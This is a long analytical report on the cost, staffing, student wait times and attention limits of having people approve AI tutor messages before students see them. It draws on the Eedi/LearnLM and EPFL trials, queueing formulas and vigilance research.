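The hourly figures are the number of open sessions multiplied by 60 and divided by the session length in minutes. With LearnLM, tutors could keep 52% more sessions open, but each session took 31% longer, so the number they finished in an hour rose by only 16%. If supervised sessions had lasted 5.9 minutes instead of 5.1, the gain would have disappeared.

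The source of the session lengths is also uncertain. The appendix text attributes them to the simulation, while a caption attributes them to the main trial. If they came from the simulation, they measure conversations with tutors who were pretending to be teenagers. If they came from the trial, the extra minute may partly reflect LearnLM's tendency to prolong conversations, which a better model might not have.

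The estimated cost per session fell by 13.6%, based on an average UK online tutoring rate of £35.29 an hour. Nearly all of the remaining cost is the tutor's pay, because the team estimates that the model costs less than half a penny per session. Approval makes a session more than a hundred times as expensive as the model alone, so cheaper AI will hardly reduce the total. The estimate assumes that new students arrive as fast as the tutor can take them. An on-call tutor is also paid for time between students, so the real cost per session would be higher.

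Another weakness of the calculation is that it treats a tutor's breaking point as a pace she could keep up for an hour. A typical supervised session had about eight turns. Assuming one draft per turn, a tutor handling 41 sessions an hour would have to judge a draft every 11 seconds while keeping track of three or four students. The acting tutors were told to revise drafts until they were fully happy with them, but the report doesn't include how many faults they caught under that load. Handling more sessions per hour is only a gain if the checking stays as good. Because the simulation had six tutors and didn't measure how well they checked drafts, it is best treated as a rough guide to how much faster review might be than tutoring.

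### The trials that followed

Eedi and Google DeepMind began a larger trial in April 2026. Its public registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), planned for about 1,200 students in ten UK schools, and *Launched* later put the number at 1,525. Each student stays in one of four groups throughout: written and video material, a human tutor, LearnLM-style tutoring with information about the current question, or the same tutoring with the student's history added. The main measure is STAR Maths, a standardised test from another company, which should be a much better guide to lasting learning than performance on the next question on the platform.

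In both AI groups, a tutor again reviews every message before the student sees it, so this trial will not show what an AI tutor would do without review either. Its planners prioritized testing whether a student's history improves the AI's teaching. Tutors also rotate among the groups daily, so they may still carry habits learned from the AI into their own tutoring. Eedi promised results for summer 2026 and then for September, but none had appeared by early December.

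Further trials are under way or planned. *Bridging the Gap*, a registration from the research network J-PAL, describes a study of Eedi in about 236 UK classes with 5,900 students, running during 2026–27 until the end of June 2027. Eedi says in *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate* (2026) that a year-long evaluation in two American school districts will also measure what the tutoring costs to run, which could replace the simulation's estimate with an actual figure.

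Eedi doesn't expect to keep reading every message. Groot says the company is moving towards an AI tutor that runs independently and alerts a human moderator when a conversation goes off track, which is flagged review. Eedi has more experience of pre-send approval than any other company, and evidently sees it as a stage in building the product. Ending that approval safely will require evidence about unreviewed messages, which its first two trials were not designed to provide.

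### Course forums, where an answer can wait

Students who post on a university course forum often expect to wait hours for a reply, so a reviewer has more time to think than in a live chat. In *AI Meets Mathematics Education*, Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues (2026) describe adding an AI model to the forum of a first-year calculus course at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne.

On the forum, the model replied almost at once under a label identifying it as AI. By design, students could read each reply before the instructor checked it. He reviewed every reply within 24 hours and could endorse it, edit it, add a comment or delete it. By 25 November 2025, 154 students had asked 569 questions.

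| Instructor's decision | Share of AI answers |
|---|---|
| Endorsed unchanged | 26.3% |
| Edited | 1.4% |
| Kept, with a comment added | 27.6% |
| Deleted | 44.7% |

The instructor rejected far more than Eedi's tutors did, even though the model had done fairly well in an earlier test on 150 questions. Five calculus instructors had judged 75.3% of its answers fully correct, but they had also rated 64% of all its answers worse than the instructor's own. In live use, the instructor deleted answers mostly because they were too complicated or addressed a different question from the one the student had meant to ask, rather than for factual errors.

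Several differences could explain the gap between 74.4% approved unchanged in the Eedi trial and 26.3% endorsed here. The EPFL team used a small model that the university could run itself, and students asked open questions, sometimes as photographs of handwritten notes. LearnLM had a much easier task, with a known question and a known mistake. Eedi tutors could also repair a one-line message in seconds while a student waited, whereas the calculus instructor said editing a long explanation often took more effort than adding to it or writing a new one. An approval rate therefore depends on the reviewer's working conditions as well as the chatbot's quality, and schools should be wary of comparing the rates that vendors advertise.

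Which answers get deleted also depends on who reviews them. When Barghorn and colleagues had all five instructors rate the same 50 answers, the instructors agreed 92% of the time on correctness but only 62% on relevance, meaning whether an answer was focused or cluttered with extra material. Another instructor might have kept many of the answers that this one deleted. The researchers also had an OpenAI model grade the 150 test answers. Its ratings matched the instructors' in 55.3% of cases on average, and it was more dependable on correctness than on relevance or completeness. Such a model could help find wrong answers, but it would be least useful for catching the poor teaching that led to most of the deletions.

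The study doesn't report the instructor's hours, so it is hard to judge how much work the system saved. He edited, supplemented or deleted about 74% of the AI's answers, and he was supposed to answer students himself whenever he rejected the AI's answer. But he said some of the AI's answers gave him a useful base to build on. During development, he took about three and a half hours to rate 40 answers, or just over five minutes each. If live review took as long, he would need about 45 minutes a day to review answers to the forum's average of 8.65 daily questions, not counting time spent writing. The course had earlier received nearly 700 questions in three weeks of exam preparation. Reviewing answers to that many at the same pace would take him almost three hours a day, including weekends.

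Meanwhile, students could read answers that the instructor would later delete. Questions peaked near homework and quiz deadlines, and many came at weekends, when staff were less available. A student who posted the evening before a deadline could easily have used a misleading explanation before anyone removed it. Of the 105 forum users who answered a survey, 39% said they trusted the model enough to use its answers without always checking them, and nearly 70% said the immediate replies saved them time. Holding every answer for approval would have kept the rejected ones from students, but it would have removed the speed that most respondents valued.

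## How many reviewers a school system would need, and how long students would wait

The Eedi trial had 17 tutors for 74 tutored students, a ratio that few school systems could match. The number of reviewers a system would need depends on how often its students use a chatbot, how fast a person can review a conversation, and how many conversations happen at the same time.

### How often students use a chatbot

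Securly sells schools software that filters and monitors students' online activity, and it counts their AI conversations on school-issued devices. Securly's *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days* (2026) reports 2,252,476 conversations by 193,603 students in 1,454 American districts from 1 December 2025 to 17 April 2026, or just under 12 per student. Assuming about 85 of those days were school days, students who used a chatbot at all averaged one conversation about every seven school days.

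Volume is growing, mainly because more students are taking part. An earlier edition, Securly's *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* (2026), counted 116,950 students and about 15,000 conversations a day. The daily average rose to about 18,200 over the remaining 58 days. By April the number of students had risen by two-thirds, while the average number of conversations per student had risen only from 10 to 12, even though the count covered a much longer period.

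These counts leave out phones and home computers. They cover an average of only 133 students per district, so they probably miss most students in these districts. About three-quarters of the conversations were with Google's Gemini or OpenAI's ChatGPT. A district that logs such conversations can have someone read them the next day, but it can't easily have someone approve ChatGPT's replies before students see them. To do that, it would usually have to move students to a different product first.

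Tutoring software used in lessons gets somewhat heavier use. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education non-profit Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy during daily remedial mathematics lessons and could open Khanmigo with one click. They averaged 1.7 conversations a week, including students who had since left the remedial programme. Those still in it averaged 2.7 a week in the second year. A conversation contained roughly four student messages, so a reviewer would have had about four drafts to approve per conversation. Use was very uneven, and in a typical week about half of the students who practised didn't open a conversation.

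The numbers are much larger across all Khanmigo users. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports an average of 269,000 interactions with Khanmigo on weekdays, but doesn't define an interaction. Khan Academy's account of its product tests counts 1.35 million conversations, which it calls threads, during one 12-day test, or at least 112,500 a day. At the reviewing pace used in the next part, approving them all would take about 2,700 hours a day, or some 455 people working six hours each.

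All these figures could rise quickly. Khan Academy says that only about 15% of students with access to Khanmigo use it, and has redesigned the tutor to offer help without being asked. In the Tennessee data, students made a mistake in 56,362 of the exercises they worked on and messaged Khanmigo during 9,362 of those. If every mistake had led to a conversation, there would have been six times as many conversations to review. But students may not reply when prompted. When Khan Academy made the chat window open by default in January 2026, Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote.

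### Reviewer hours and cost

The calculations below use estimates of 41.2 sessions per reviewer hour and £0.861 per session, both based on the simulation in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. The review pace reflects tutors working at their limit, so the staffing figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

At that pace, reviewing all the conversations in Securly's count would take about 54,700 hours and cost about £1.9 million. Securly counted the conversations, but the time and cost are estimates that hold only if reviewers would handle American students' conversations on any subject as fast as British tutors handled short messages about mathematics, and for the same pay.

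The total comes to about £10 per student, or 38 hours per district over 20 weeks, which is less than two hours a week. An average district could pay one person part-time to read everything after the event, even if each conversation took three times as long as assumed. These districts therefore don't yet have too much to read. Pre-send approval is harder because the two hours of work arrive a few minutes at a time, whenever students use the chatbot, so somebody has to be on duty throughout.

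Schools would need many more reviewers if students used a chatbot every school day. In a district of 50,000 students, one session each per day would take about 1,214 hours to review at 41.2 sessions an hour. Both the district's size and the session rate are assumed, and the session rate is about seven times that of Securly's users. If each reviewer spends six hours a day reviewing (also assumed), the district needs about 202 reviewers, or one for every 250 students. With classes of 25, that is one extra adult for every ten classes. Over a school year of 190 days, review would cost about £164 per student and £8.2 million in total.

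The next table shows how many reviewers the same district would need at other levels of use and reviewing speeds. The slowest speed, 12 conversations an hour, allows five minutes for each, about as long as the calculus instructor in Lausanne needed to rate one long answer. The fastest, 80 an hour, is an assumed pace for skimming.

| Conversations per student per school day | Reviewers at 12 an hour | Reviewers at 41.2 an hour | Reviewers at 80 an hour | Yearly cost per student at 41.2 an hour |
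|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (users counted by Securly) | 97 | 28 | 15 | £23 |
| 0.34 (students followed by Oreopoulos and Low) | 236 | 69 | 35 | £56 |
| 1 (assumed) | 694 | 202 | 104 | £164 |
| 3 (assumed) | 2,083 | 607 | 313 | £491 |

The estimates range from 15 reviewers to more than 2,000, so a district that wants a useful figure has to measure its own chatbot use and time its own reviewers. The estimate in the second row is probably too high, because Khanmigo conversations were short. Even so, review would cost several times as much as the whole tutoring programme, which Oreopoulos and Low estimate at roughly $15 per student a year.

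Reviewers' speed matters as much as the number of conversations, and it depends heavily on how much the chatbot writes. LearnLM was instructed to keep messages to one line where possible, but a general assistant often answers in several paragraphs. If it sends four replies of 250 words each and a reviewer reads 240 words a minute, she needs more than four minutes to read the chatbot's side of the conversation, before she checks a calculation or reads what the student wrote. That would limit her to about 14 conversations an hour. A district could cut its review bill by two-thirds by persuading the vendor to make the chatbot briefer, and students might well prefer shorter replies.

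The staffing figures are also based on conversations arriving evenly through the day. If half of the sessions in the 50,000-student district fell within two of the six school hours, the district would need about 303 reviewers during those hours instead of 202. If it hired only enough reviewers for the average hour, students would have to wait during busy hours, and some reviewers would be idle at other times.

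### How long a student would wait

Under pre-send approval, students waiting for replies form a queue. Engineers have studied such queues since the early twentieth century, when the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang worked out how many lines and operators a telephone exchange needed. His method starts with the offered load, which is the number of items that arrive per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes. This equals the average number of reviewers who would be busy if no item ever had to wait.

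If each student in a class of 30 triggers one draft a minute, and a reviewer takes 15 seconds (0.25 minutes) to approve each draft, the class would keep 30 × 0.25 = 7.5 reviewers continuously busy. The drafting rate and review time are both assumed, though 15 seconds is slightly more time than the 11 seconds per draft implied by the simulation.

Seven reviewers can't keep up with that load, because they clear 28 drafts a minute while 30 arrive. The backlog grows by two drafts a minute, so after half an hour 60 are waiting. A student who writes then will wait more than two minutes for a reviewer to open the draft reply to her message.

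Eight reviewers can keep up on average, but students still wait, because messages come in irregular bursts and some drafts take longer to check than others. The Erlang C formula gives the chance that a new draft finds every reviewer busy. For a load a and n reviewers, with n greater than a:

C = T / (S + T)

T = (aⁿ / n!) × n / (n − a)

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!

Here n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. S adds up the weights of all the situations in which at least one reviewer is free, and T is the weight of those in which none is. The mean time in the queue, averaged over all drafts including those that don't wait, is

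W = C × s / (n − a)

where s is the average time to review one draft. With a = 7.5 and n = 8, S is about 949 and T about 3,973, so C is 0.81. The mean queue is therefore 0.81 × 15 / 0.5, or about 24 seconds. The divisor, n − a, is the spare capacity. It is only half a reviewer here, and a ninth person triples it.

| Reviewers | Drafts that have to wait | Mean time in the queue | Drafts that wait more than 30 seconds | Mean time including the review |
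|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 81% | 24 seconds | 30% | 39 seconds |
| 9 | 51% | 5 seconds | 2.5% | 20 seconds |
| 10 | 31% | 2 seconds | 0.2% | 17 seconds |

Extra staff can shorten the queue but not the review, so the average wait cannot fall much below 15 seconds, plus the few seconds the chatbot takes to write the draft. Adding a tenth reviewer shortens the wait by three seconds and leaves each reviewer idle for a quarter of the time.

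The formula assumes that messages arrive at random and that review times vary widely, with many short and a few long. The first assumption fails when a lesson starts. If a teacher tells all 30 students to begin and they write at the same time, nine reviewers will need about a minute to reach the last message.

Erlang C also assumes that students keep sending messages at the same rate however long they wait. This suits a homework service in which several hundred students each write now and then, but it suits a single class less well, because a student waiting for a reply usually doesn't write again. Suppose each student takes 45 seconds to read a reply and answer it, so that she would send one message a minute if there were no queue. With eight reviewers, a version of the model for a fixed group of 30 gives a mean wait in the queue of about 4 seconds, compared with 24 seconds under Erlang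 C. With seven reviewers, the fixed-group model gives about 8 seconds. These waits reduce the number of drafts the class gets through from 30 a minute to about 28 with eight reviewers and 26.5 with seven.

Under either model, a class where all students use the chatbot at once needs seven to nine reviewers, or one for every three or four students. This fits the simulation, in which tutors reached their limit at 3.5 open sessions. A school with that many spare adults could have them teach small groups directly, without the chatbot.

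A teacher reviewing drafts alone could keep up only if her class sent far fewer messages. If each of the 30 students sent one every ten minutes, she would spend three-quarters of the lesson approving drafts (a load of 0.75), and each draft would wait an average of 45 seconds before she opened it, according to the Erlang C formula.

### Pooling classes

Sharing reviewers between classes greatly shortens the wait. Suppose ten of these classes run at the same time, each with its own team of eight reviewers. By the Erlang C formula, a draft waits an average of 24 seconds for a reviewer. If the same 80 reviewers take drafts from all ten classes, the average wait falls to 1.4 seconds, because reviewers who would otherwise be idle in one class can take drafts waiting in another.

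A district could instead use the gain from pooling to employ fewer reviewers. With a single pool of 77, the wait in the queue is about 6 seconds, compared with 5 seconds for 90 reviewers split into ten separate teams of nine. But pooling doesn't reduce the amount of work. The ten classes produce enough to keep 75 reviewers fully occupied, and with fewer than 75 the backlog grows however the district assigns them.

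Pooling also loses some of the benefits of human review. Tutors in the Eedi trial edited messages to greet students they had helped before, which a reviewer in a pool of 77 can rarely do. A pooled reviewer may also have to switch from chemistry to French to a worrying remark from a student. The district could split the pool by subject so that reviewers understand what they approve, but the smaller pools would have longer queues. And when all ten classes start at the same time, their busiest periods coincide, so pooling helps least when demand is highest.

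### Evenings and weekends

Students also use chatbots outside school hours. Westwell's *AI in education* reports that EdChat, the chatbot South Australia's education department built for its schools, was used mostly during school hours but also in the evenings and on weekends. The NSW Department of Education tells parents that students can log in to its chatbot from home. The share of use outside normal hours is higher at universities. LearnWise, which sells AI assistants to universities, says in *AI In Education* that over 41% of conversations took place outside office hours, rising to 45% by the end of the academic year.

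If the 50,000-student district had the same 41% share, about 83 of its 202 reviewers would have to work evenings, nights or weekends. School pupils may well use the chatbot less at those hours than university students do, but staffing costs wouldn't fall in proportion, because someone has to watch the queue even when it is almost empty.

Suppose the whole service produces one draft every two minutes late in the evening. A single reviewer could review each one almost immediately and would be busy for an eighth of her shift. At eight drafts per session, she would handle fewer than four sessions an hour, and each would cost more than £9 instead of £0.86. Keeping one reviewer on duty for every hour of the year outside 190 six-hour school days would cost about £269,000 at the British tutoring rate of £35.29 an hour. That is a little over £5 per student for the large district. A school of 1,000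 that bought the same cover alone would pay £269 per student, more than the daytime review in the earlier example.

Vendors can staff overnight review more easily than schools can, because one shift can cover many districts. But the reviewers would then work for the company whose product they were checking. A district that doesn't want this can shut off the chatbot when its own reviewers go home, or hold questions until morning. Either choice removes help during the hours when no teacher is available, which is much of what a chatbot adds.

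Reviewing conversations after they end takes roughly the same number of hours, but students don't have to wait. A reviewer can read Sunday night's conversations on Monday morning.

### What waiting does to students

The best evidence on delay comes from Khan Academy, where students' conversations with its chatbot, Khanmigo, had slightly more turns when it replied a few seconds sooner. Khanmigo checks students' mathematics with a separate program before it answers. In *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned conversations to the existing version or one in which that program wrote shorter notes. The shorter notes cut the median time to a full reply by 32.7% and increased the number of turns per conversation by 4.65%, give or take 3 percentage points. Khan Academy reports an average reduction of three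 seconds in what appears to be the same test, which suggests that replies had taken about nine seconds.

The effect is small, roughly one extra message for every five conversations with four student messages each. Speed may not be the only cause, since shorter notes could have changed what Khanmigo went on to write. A second test supports speed as the cause because it only skipped the mathematics check in other subjects. In that test, replies came about 6% sooner and turns rose by 2.6%.

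Students can take more turns without thinking more. In a third test, Udeshi and colleagues cut the checking program's advice to the tutor. Replies started 8% sooner and turns rose by nearly 8%, but the share of students who engaged actively with the problem fell by 18%. The change also made Khanmigo much less likely to give away the answer, and the researchers think students used some of the extra turns to ask for it.

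*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) covers longer delays. Adults received an hour of tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, from one of various AI models. Median reply times ran from 1.9 seconds for the fastest model to 31 seconds for the slowest, which is within the range that a human reviewer would add. Students sent fewer messages to slower models (a rank correlation of −0.81 across 12 models). In 1,137 mathematics sessions, faster replies were associated with more messages, more messages with more correct practice, and more correct practice with larger gains on the test. The verbal sessions showed no significant links of this kind.

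The delays were not assigned at random, and slower models differ from faster ones in other ways. Longer delays also leave room for fewer exchanges in a fixed hour, whether or not the student loses interest. Students who used the slowest model still gained about as much as those who used a much cheaper model from Google. Thirteen-year-olds with other tabs open may be less willing to sit through a 31-second pause than Northcutt and colleagues' participants, who were paid and mostly aged 18 to 23.

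Students might be more patient if they knew a person was checking the reply. Udeshi and colleagues say Khanmigo's users tolerate longer waits than users of general chatbots because they understand that the software is doing extra checks. A direct test would be fairly easy. Researchers could delay the same chatbot's replies by 5, 20 or 40 seconds at random, then count how many students leave and how many get the next problem right. Khan Academy already runs experiments of this kind.

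The effect of a delay also depends on the student's alternative to the chatbot. Westwell describes a student who was stuck and had her hand up, asked EdChat while she waited, and checked with her teacher afterwards. If approving EdChat's reply had taken 20 seconds, that would still probably have been shorter than the wait for her teacher, so pre-send approval needn't make a chatbot useless in class. It would do more damage in the evening, when the student's other option is an unreviewed app that answers at once.

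### Whether drafts save the reviewer time

A school system would need fewer reviewers, and students would wait less, if approving a draft took much less time than writing a reply. Hospitals and clinics have tried having staff review drafts on a larger scale than schools have, because patients now send doctors many messages through online portals. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, in which a language model drafted the reply. Most used simulated or anonymised messages, but a smaller group tested the drafts in live inboxes, often with GPT-4 inside Epic's medical records software.

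Raters often judged the drafts to be at least as informative and clear as clinicians' own replies, and several studies found them more empathetic. In live use, however, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did. The drafts were also generally longer than what clinicians write. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that their burden had eased. A district that pilots pre-send approval should therefore time its reviewers, because their opinions of the drafts may be more favourable than the measured time savings justify.

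A little algebra shows why good drafts can fail to save time. Suppose a reviewer takes r seconds to read a draft and w seconds to write a reply herself, and that a share p of drafts can go out unchanged. If she writes her own reply whenever a draft won't do, she spends r + (1 − p) × w seconds per message. That is less than w only when

p > r / w

Assuming a reviewer takes 15 seconds to read a draft and 60 to write a response from scratch, drafts save time if more than 25% are usable unchanged. The Eedi tutors sent 74.4% of drafts unchanged, well above that threshold, while the Lausanne instructor endorsed 26.3%, barely above it. If long drafts take 40 seconds to read, the threshold rises to 67%. Light editing is quicker than starting again, which lowers the threshold somewhat. But when drafts are long and nearly all need changes, as in the clinics, the time saved can easily disappear.

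AI drafting is better suited to tutoring than to medicine, at least when the messages are short and the software already has the question and the student's mistake. Several studies in the review also linked better clinical drafts to giving the model more context, such as the doctor's latest assessment and plan. A teacher reviewing a general homework chatbot, where any subject can come up, is probably closer to the clinician's position than to the Eedi tutor's.

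Guo and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,700 physicians in which messages asking for medical advice were associated with significantly more after-hours work. Other studies describe constant shifts of attention and a heavier mental load. Clinicians can now bill Medicare, the American public insurer, for some message exchanges that take them more than five minutes in a week. A school that asks teachers to approve drafts between lessons would add a similar inbox to a job that already has one, and the hours in the table above would not appear in any budget.

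Even in the Eedi simulation, where the drafts were good, the saving was modest. Tutors without AI handled 35.4 sessions an hour. At that rate, the district with one session per student per day would need about 235 people to tutor all its students, compared with 202 to approve the chatbot's drafts. Reviewing every message would therefore require about one-seventh fewer people, and if drafts saved as little time as they did in some of the clinics, it might not reduce staffing at all.

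## Whether attention lasts when faults are rare

The staffing figures above are based on the assumptions that a reviewer catches faults as reliably in her sixth hour as in her first, and as reliably when one conversation in a hundred is faulty as when half are. Psychologists have tested both assumptions since the 1940s, mostly with clocks, letters and X-ray images, and have found good reason to doubt them. People become worse at detecting targets as a monitoring task goes on, which is called the vigilance decrement. They also miss targets more often when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect.

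### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British air force wanted to know why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied their working conditions and built a laboratory imitation, described in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). For two hours, observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps against a plain white background and reported when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. Their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

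Mackworth also tried to stop the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of 75 years of this research, reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call during the watch or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it. Urging observers to be especially attentive made no difference, so reminders to stay alert may not help a school's reviewers either.

Later work suggests a similar time course. Kamrud, Borghetti and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, write that the decrement typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, that half of it occurs in the first 15, and that it comes sooner in harder tasks. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, a review of remedies, cites a 15% drop in detection over 30 minutes of a monotonous task. These figures are group averages. Hemmerich and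 colleagues note that individuals rarely follow the smooth group curve and that some studies find no decline.

Breaks are the obvious remedy, but they take staff time. If reviewers in the 50,000-student district spent ten minutes on something else after every half hour of reading, the district would need about 270 reviewers instead of 202. The break length is assumed, and less staff time would be lost if reviewers could do other useful work in those ten minutes.

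### Why detection falls

One explanation for the decline in attention is that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource faster than the brain can restore it. Several studies support this, finding steeper declines in more demanding tasks and in people short of sleep. A competing explanation is boredom. People in one study did worse on an undemanding task than when they had two tasks at once, and people in other studies reported more stray thoughts as time went on. According to a third group of theories, priorities change as the mind keeps weighing the task against more rewarding things it could be doing. Rewards improve performance, though Hemmerich and colleagues report that the improvement is brief.

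Each theory implies a different remedy. A tired reviewer needs shorter shifts, a bored one needs more varied work, and one who sees no point in the task needs evidence that catching faults makes a difference. The theories could all be partly right. One experiment found marked declines under light and heavy mental load but not under moderate load, though other researchers have not always reproduced this result. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026), an editorial introducing a collection of new studies, concludes that several causes interact and that no single theory explains the decline. Chat review could easily tire and bore the same person, since following a student's algebra takes effort and finding nothing wrong with the chatbot's reply is dull.

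### Rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. In the classic demonstration, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people screen mock baggage. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30% (recounted in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Wolfe and Michael Van Wert later proposed that people who seldom find a target stop searching sooner and demand more evidence before reporting one. Researchers have found the effect in radiologists and airport screeners as well as students, so professional training doesn't remove it.

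The two effects can compound each other. According to *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, people miss more targets when targets are rare, and this difference grows the longer they spend on the task.

A school would need weeks of records to notice a drop in a reviewer's hit rate. At the pace used in the staffing estimates, a reviewer reads about 247 conversations in six hours, and at an assumed prevalence of 1%, only two or three contain a fault. If she caught 70% of faults instead of 93%, her average catch would fall from 2.3 faults a day to 1.7.

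### Missing more without seeing less well

A reviewer may miss more faults because she has become worse at recognising them, or because she now needs to be more suspicious before she marks one. Signal detection theory, which Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate*, separates these two possibilities. It assumes that every conversation arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty conversations arouse more on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap because some sound replies look odd and some faulty ones look fine. The reviewer marks a fault whenever her suspicion passes a certain level.

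Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion that faulty and sound conversations arouse. The criterion, c, is the level at which she decides to mark a fault. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the hit rate and F the share of sound items she marks as faults. The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(50%) is 0, z(93%) is 1.48 and z(7%) is −1.48. A criterion of zero means she leans neither way, and a positive one means she is reluctant to mark anything.

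The next table applies these formulas to the rise in misses that Wolfe and colleagues measured. The starting false-alarm rate of 7% is an assumption, and each of the last three rows shows a different way for misses to reach 30%.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 93% | 7% | 2.95 | 0 |
| Demands more evidence | 70% | 0.8% | 2.95 | 0.95 |
| Has become a worse judge | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
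| Pays no attention to a quarter of the items | 70% | 5% | 2.14 | 0.55 |

The reviewer in the second row can tell faulty conversations from sound ones exactly as well as before. Among 10,000 conversations with 100 faults, she now misses 30 faults instead of 7, but her false alarms fall from 693 to about 75. Her total mistakes drop from 700 to about 105, so she has improved by that measure, even though more than four times as many faults reach students.

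If she wanted only to be right as often as possible, she would become stricter still. For a prevalence of p, the criterion that minimises total mistakes is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

which comes to 1.56 when p is 1% and d′ is 2.95. At that setting she would miss 53 of the 100 faults and raise just 12 false alarms. For a neutral criterion (c = 0) to be the best choice, the school would have to regard one missed fault as being as bad as 99 false alarms. That is a sensible exchange rate for a sign of self-harm and an absurd one for a clumsy hint, so a reviewer checking for both needs two different criteria.

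The reviewer in the last row judges well when she is reading, but she isn't paying attention for a quarter of the items and passes them all. The formulas then give a lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, but neither describes what happened. Skinner and Giesbrecht warn against relying on the detection rate alone, because it can't distinguish the rows of this table. A school would also need the false-alarm rate, and even both rates together may not identify lapses.

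### Which of the two changes

Research mostly suggests that people miss rare targets because they need stronger evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion), not because they become worse at telling targets from non-targets (lower sensitivity). In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where 1% to 30% of the images contained a target with one where 40% to 60% did. The criterion was 1.80 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), a very large effect. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, and the confidence interval included zero.

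The direction of the shift in criterion is hardly in doubt, but its true size is probably smaller than 1.80. Smaller studies in the analysis reported bigger shifts, which often means that disappointing results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

Researchers disagree much more about what changes over a long shift. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from noise, usually fell, by 0.71 standard deviations on average. Critics later argued that much of this drop came from how sensitivity is calculated. Observers in these tasks raise very few false alarms. If an observer who raises almost none becomes more reluctant to report a signal, her hits can fall while her false alarms have almost no room to fall, so her calculated sensitivity drops even if her actual sensitivity hasn't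 changed.

The critics tested their argument by asking participants to watch for names of four-legged animals among names of ordinary objects. For one group, they added names of animals without four legs to tempt people into false alarms. When they analyzed only the responses to targets and these added names, participants' criterion for responding had become stricter over time, but their sensitivity had not fallen.

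Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts are real but don't think they justify concluding that sensitivity never declines. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a newer method, which fits a curve to responses at different signal strengths. The first study to use it, led by Jason McCarley, found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses of attention. Later studies confirmed only the stricter criterion and the increase in lapses. Lupiáñez and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by McCarley whose title reports changes in bias, lapses and guesses "but not sensitivity".

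The evidence therefore suggests that reviewers miss rare faults more because they grow reluctant to flag them or stop paying attention than because they lose the ability to judge. This is fairly good news for schools, which can change a reviewer's schedule and instructions more easily than her ability to spot errors.

### Feedback can help or harm

Telling people how they are doing seems to reduce the vigilance decrement. In an 18-minute experiment in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, d′ fell by 1.09 standardised units between the first and last of ten blocks for people who received no feedback, and by 0.40 for those who received it periodically. The size of both falls is open to the criticism about false alarms, but the group with feedback also kept up its hits better.

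Feedback after every item appears to make the low-prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift was 0.97 standard deviations larger in studies that gave such feedback than in those that gave none. They explain that when targets are rare, nearly every message confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. The studies also differed in other ways, but experiments on road hazards and blood cells also suggest that this feedback worsens the effect. Summaries after a block of items had no detectable effect, although that evidence came from a single publication.

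A chat reviewer rarely learns whether the replies she passed were sound, so laboratory studies that give constant feedback may overstate how many faults she would miss. But when people in experiments sorted, without feedback, items that varied along a continuous scale, they widened a category as its members became rarer. Poor teaching is also a matter of degree, so by spring a reviewer could be flagging hints she would have passed in September. The reported fault rate would then stay level while the chatbot improved.

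Kunar and colleagues tested deliberately false feedback. Their 60 participants, none with medical training, searched 500 mammogram images, 20 of which contained a cancer. After each block, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers but that their own miss rate was about 40%. That group missed fewer cancers than people who received no feedback, but it raised more false alarms and was no better at telling images with cancer from those without. A school that misled its reviewers like this would deserve to lose their trust. In a separate experiment, stressing the medical importance of the search was enough to reduce misses. Signing a pledge to do one's best helped people search for letters but not for cancers, perhaps because they already saw the cancer task as important.

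### How much is mind wandering

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested whether people miss rare targets because their minds wander. They analysed data from 60 online participants, who each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the software asked whether the participant had been thinking about the search or something else.

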